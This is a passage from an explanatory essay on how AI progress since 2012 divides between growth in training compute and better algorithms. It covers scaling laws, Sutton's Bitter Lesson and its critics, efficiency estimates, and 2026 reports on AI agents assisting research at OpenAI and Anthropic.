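Running old programs on new computers distorts the comparison in a similar way. Rebel's programmer wrote it for the computers of the 1990s, and with a machine 200 times as fast he would presumably have tested more changes and written a different program. Hippke's match gives Rebel the speed without the years of work that the speed would have allowed. In both experiments, therefore, some of the gains attributed to programming are ones that people could find only because their computers had become faster. None of the chess tests measures the size of these gains, which could account for most of the difference between Rebel and Stockfish or only a little of it.

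## How progress since 2012 divides between computing power and ideas

After 2012, AI developers increased their computing power faster than ever before and kept finding better methods. They published enough about both for researchers to estimate how much each contributed, which nobody could do for the 1960s.

### From two graphics cards to GPT-4

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in a yearly contest in which programs name the main object in a photograph. Each program could make five guesses per photograph from 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

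Like LeCun's digit reader, AlexNet moved small sets of weights across the image and learned by backpropagation, but it had 60 million weights instead of fewer than 10,000. It also used some newer ideas, including a type of unit that made training several times faster. It learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected with the help of thousands of online workers. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards, which sold to video gamers for about $500 each.

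Together, the cards used to train AlexNet could do about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, some 1.8 million times as many as the 1975 PDP-10. Moravec had said in 1976 that vision needed computers about a million times faster than the ones AI laboratories had. The two figures agree partly by luck, since he meant the power needed to see as well as a person, and AlexNet learned only one narrow skill. Still, a network that learned from examples beat the hand-built programs within a few years of when $1,000 could first buy that much power.

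Progress in language followed a similar route. IBM's speech group had predicted the next word by counting three-word sequences, and later researchers used neural networks that processed a passage one word at a time. In 2017 eight people, most of them at Google, published the transformer, in which every word draws information directly from other words, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. The transformer suits graphics chips because it can process all the words of a training passage at once. OpenAI then trained transformers to predict the next token of text and kept enlarging them.

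| System | Weights | Operations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | under 10,000 | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 60 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transformer for translation, 2017 | 213 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.5 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | unpublished | about 2 × 10²⁵ (outsiders' estimate) |

From AlexNet to GPT-4, training compute grew about 40-million-fold, or a little over fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar rate for the models trained with the most compute.

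Developers also added a second stage of training after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, as Turing had proposed doing with a child machine. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained this way to reason at length before answering.

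### What a scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve as they grow. They used a measure of error called the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a well-proportioned model trained with compute C, they found that

loss = a × C^(−0.05),

where a is a constant. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent. The formula gives the results of spending more.

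| Compute | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 times | 1.78 | 17% |
| 100 times | 1.59 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 1.42 | 24% |

Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11 percent. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a million.

Those are poor returns, but developers could predict them. McCarthy had been waiting for a discovery that might come next year or in five centuries. A company with a scaling law could train some small models cheaply, extend the line, and know roughly what loss a hundred million dollars would buy. Minsky and Papert had found this kind of measurement lacking in the neural network research of the 1980s, and for predicting text the result was encouraging. But the formula gives only the loss, and nobody could tell from it whether a model with a loss of 1.6 would be able to do algebra.

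The law also changes with the training method. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been building networks too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but trained on about a fifth as much text, using nearly as much compute. By the group's formula, a model with Gopher's ratio of weights to text would have needed about three and a half times as much compute as Chinchilla to match it. The idea behind this improvement was simple, but probably only a laboratory able to train hundreds of models would have found it.

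### Sutton's lesson and its critics

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, Richard Sutton argued from chess, Go, speech and vision that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning. Researchers prefer to build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first and satisfies them. But the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge often makes it harder to use the faster computers that arrive a few years later. The lesson is bitter because researchers had wanted success to come from their own understanding.

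Sutton thought people kept making this mistake because they planned as if computing power would stay the same. For much of AI's early history that was a sensible assumption. Suppose built-in knowledge helps a program as much as ten times more compute would. The machines AI researchers used got faster by about 5 percent a year between 1964 and 1990, so a method without that knowledge would have needed 47 years to catch up, longer than most careers. At the fivefold yearly growth in compute since 2012, it needs 17 months.

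Rodney Brooks replied within a week in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that networks like AlexNet succeed partly because people designed them to detect the same thing anywhere in a picture, which is a way of building in human knowledge. People also design the rest of the network and collect and label the examples, and a child needs far fewer examples. He added that chips were no longer improving as they used to, and that the energy and money spent ought to count.

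Later work on design has mostly supported Sutton's view. In 2020 a Google group applied a transformer to images and left out most of the structure Brooks had mentioned. The transformer did slightly worse than the older kind of network when both were trained on about a million photographs, and better when both were trained on 300 million. Built-in knowledge had been a substitute for data and was no longer needed once there was enough data, although people still had to design the transformer.

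Brooks was right that chips would not improve fast enough to support the trend. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the amount of computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Cheaper chips therefore explain only a small part of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Developers supplied the remaining factor of nearly four by spending more money and training for longer, which they can't keep doing indefinitely.

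Sara Hooker, then at Google, made a different objection in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if another idea is better. Suitable chips for neural networks took decades to arrive, and demand for better video games drove their development. She cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats. A year later another group did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

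If Hooker is right, Sutton's list of victories is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods that run badly on graphics chips were never fairly tested. Symbolic AI once had its own hardware, computers built for Lisp, but these never received anything like the investment that has since gone into graphics chips. Testing her claim properly would mean spending billions of dollars on chips for methods that most researchers have abandoned. Her argument is a good reason to doubt that neural networks are the only route, though it casts little doubt on how well they now work.

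### Is scale enough?

Sutton doubts that today's language models are a good example of his lesson. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet before helping to found OpenAI, spoke to Patel two months later. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He also said that important ideas had needed only modest computing power. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer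 paper used more than 64.

The computing power used to train the transformer was modest only by modern standards. The larger translation model in "Attention Is All You Need" was trained for three and a half days on eight chips. That took about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would have taken the 1975 PDP-10 roughly 400,000 years.

Later results don't fit the idea that pretraining had run its course. In late 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own computer code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.02 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen seven times as fast. The loss figures alone can't show whether the company used more compute or made better use of it.

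Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, answered by publishing the company's own figures on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he explains that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports his comparison of OpenAI's models in its article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability index combines scores on many tests.

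| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest experiment in plain scaling at the time, and it has the lowest loss in the table. Yet o1 and o3, which predicted text no better than GPT-4o, scored well above GPT-4.5 after reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index of this kind, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length.

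### Splitting the gains

To separate the contributions of compute and algorithms, researchers measure how much less compute is needed each year to get the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Training a network to match AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. They stressed that these savings multiply with hardware gains, so both matter over time.

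The most general estimate so far is that of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on one scale of capability using 1,324 scores on 38 tests, then related capability to training compute F by the formula

capability = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method gave an average k of 0.168. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year. About 0.30 of that would have come with no extra compute, which is equivalent to the compute needed for the same result falling about sixfold each year (e^(0.30/0.168)).

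The remaining 0.25 units should then have come from compute. By the formula, a gain of that size requires 4.5 times as much compute each year, close to the fivefold growth that other researchers measured directly. Algorithms therefore account for slightly more than half of the progress.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly saving in compute | Algorithms' share, if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
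| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 25% |
| Language models, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 41% |
| Many tests, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 53% |

Each share is the natural logarithm of the yearly saving, divided by the sum of the two logarithms. The shares can't be read as a trend because the estimates cover different tasks and because Hernandez and Brown kept the standard at AlexNet's level instead of following the best models.

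Ho and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain their result is. One generation of Meta's models gave a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly saving, while another gave 0.12 and twentyfold. A lower k means that extra compute helps less within a family of models, so the formula assigns more of the overall gain to better algorithms. Their full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold, and the share from algorithms could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

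The algorithmic part can be large. For example, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on their scale, and GPT-5, released about five months later, scores 2.65. At a k of 0.168, compute alone would have had to grow 28-fold to produce that difference, but OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

But some of what the formula counts as better algorithms is computing power used after training. Models like GPT-5 generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the formula includes only the compute used in training. Neither the extra computation nor the idea of training models to reason this way would have raised scores much without the other, so credit is as hard to divide between them as it is between alpha-beta and Deep Blue's chips.

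In his December post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, the largest models would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by early 2026, at least 25 times as many as those Claude models.

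These are a company's statements about itself, and Anthropic would benefit from a reputation for getting more out of its computers than its rivals do. The figures are easier to believe, however, because McCandlish used them to argue for a change that would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. Some laws apply only to models above a threshold of training compute, and McCandlish argued for lowering it from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

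### Many small ideas or a few large ones

Many of the best-known ideas came from small groups. The AlexNet paper had three authors and the transformer paper eight. Attention, the transformer's main ingredient, came from a Montreal group of three in 2014. This looks a little more like McCarthy's picture than Reddy's, though none of these researchers needed to be an Einstein. Papers on making models larger had more authors, and GPT-3's has 31.

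In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and his colleagues tried to trace the savings to particular ideas. An earlier estimate was that language models became more than 20,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from published work brought the total to under a hundredfold. They found most of the missing gain by comparing the transformer with the older word-by-word networks at increasing sizes. The transformer's advantage is small in a small network and grows with compute. With that included, they could explain a gain of about 7,000-fold, most of it from the transformer.

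So one large idea seems to matter more than all the small ones, but only for people with enough computing power to benefit from it. Tom Davidson gives a simplified example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). A technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. Someone who tried it only at the smaller size might well drop it. Karpathy's little image transformer and the one on the Commodore 64 are real examples of this effect.

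### Computing power as a source of ideas

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories use computers to find algorithms as well as to train the final model, so this is consistent with what he wrote about algorithms. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of that money went on the final training of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments.

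Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for this that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Progress requires researchers to come up with ideas worth running and computers to find out which of them work. Doubling only the labour raises the rate of progress 1.46-fold, and doubling only the compute raises it 1.37-fold. To double the rate, a laboratory has to double both, or employ three and a half times as many researchers with the same compute.

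The exponents are rough guesses about the laboratories of 2026, but they can be applied to the case Moravec worked through for Hanson, in which a field that spends equally on people and computers fires seven-eighths of the people and buys hardware with the savings. Under the formula, progress would slow to 42 percent of its previous rate, which supports Moravec's hesitation.

A laboratory with the same staff but a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35 percent of the rate. Its algorithms would cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 1.9 a year instead of six. If insight lets people do more with less compute, then by this measure more than half of each year's insight depends on the other nine-tenths of the computers.

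With a millionth of the compute, the rate falls 500-fold. No formula fitted to modern laboratories can be trusted when extrapolated that far, and researchers in the 1970s could have looked for ideas that needed fewer experiments. But the estimate shows how people as able as today's researchers could have worked for decades at 1 MIPS and found very little of what later worked.

### Who has the ideas now

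AI systems have begun to do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that the company's AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and fixed faults. High-level planning was a minimal part of their output, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. The company expected computing power to become a more important limit as agents removed other limits.

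OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. In October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to give agents. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

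For the November report, researchers also said where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

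Anthropic gives a similar account of Mythos Preview, a model that improved on earlier ones by an unusually large amount. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company attributing the gains it could identify to human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic kept the details secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the advance came from one idea or many.

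METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In conclusions quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the company's models had improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the change to AI, which mainly assisted people. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish noted METR's view that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

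Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers. Once he accounts for the extra computers, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. The public can't settle this, because before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

AI systems have contributed more ideas in mathematics, where Claude, by Alpöge's account, far outpaced him in the last stages of proving the Riemann hypothesis. Part of the reason may be that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, so a system can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips, and a test that uses less computing power can give the wrong answer, as in Davidson's example. One of the OpenAI researchers interviewed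 in November nevertheless had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.
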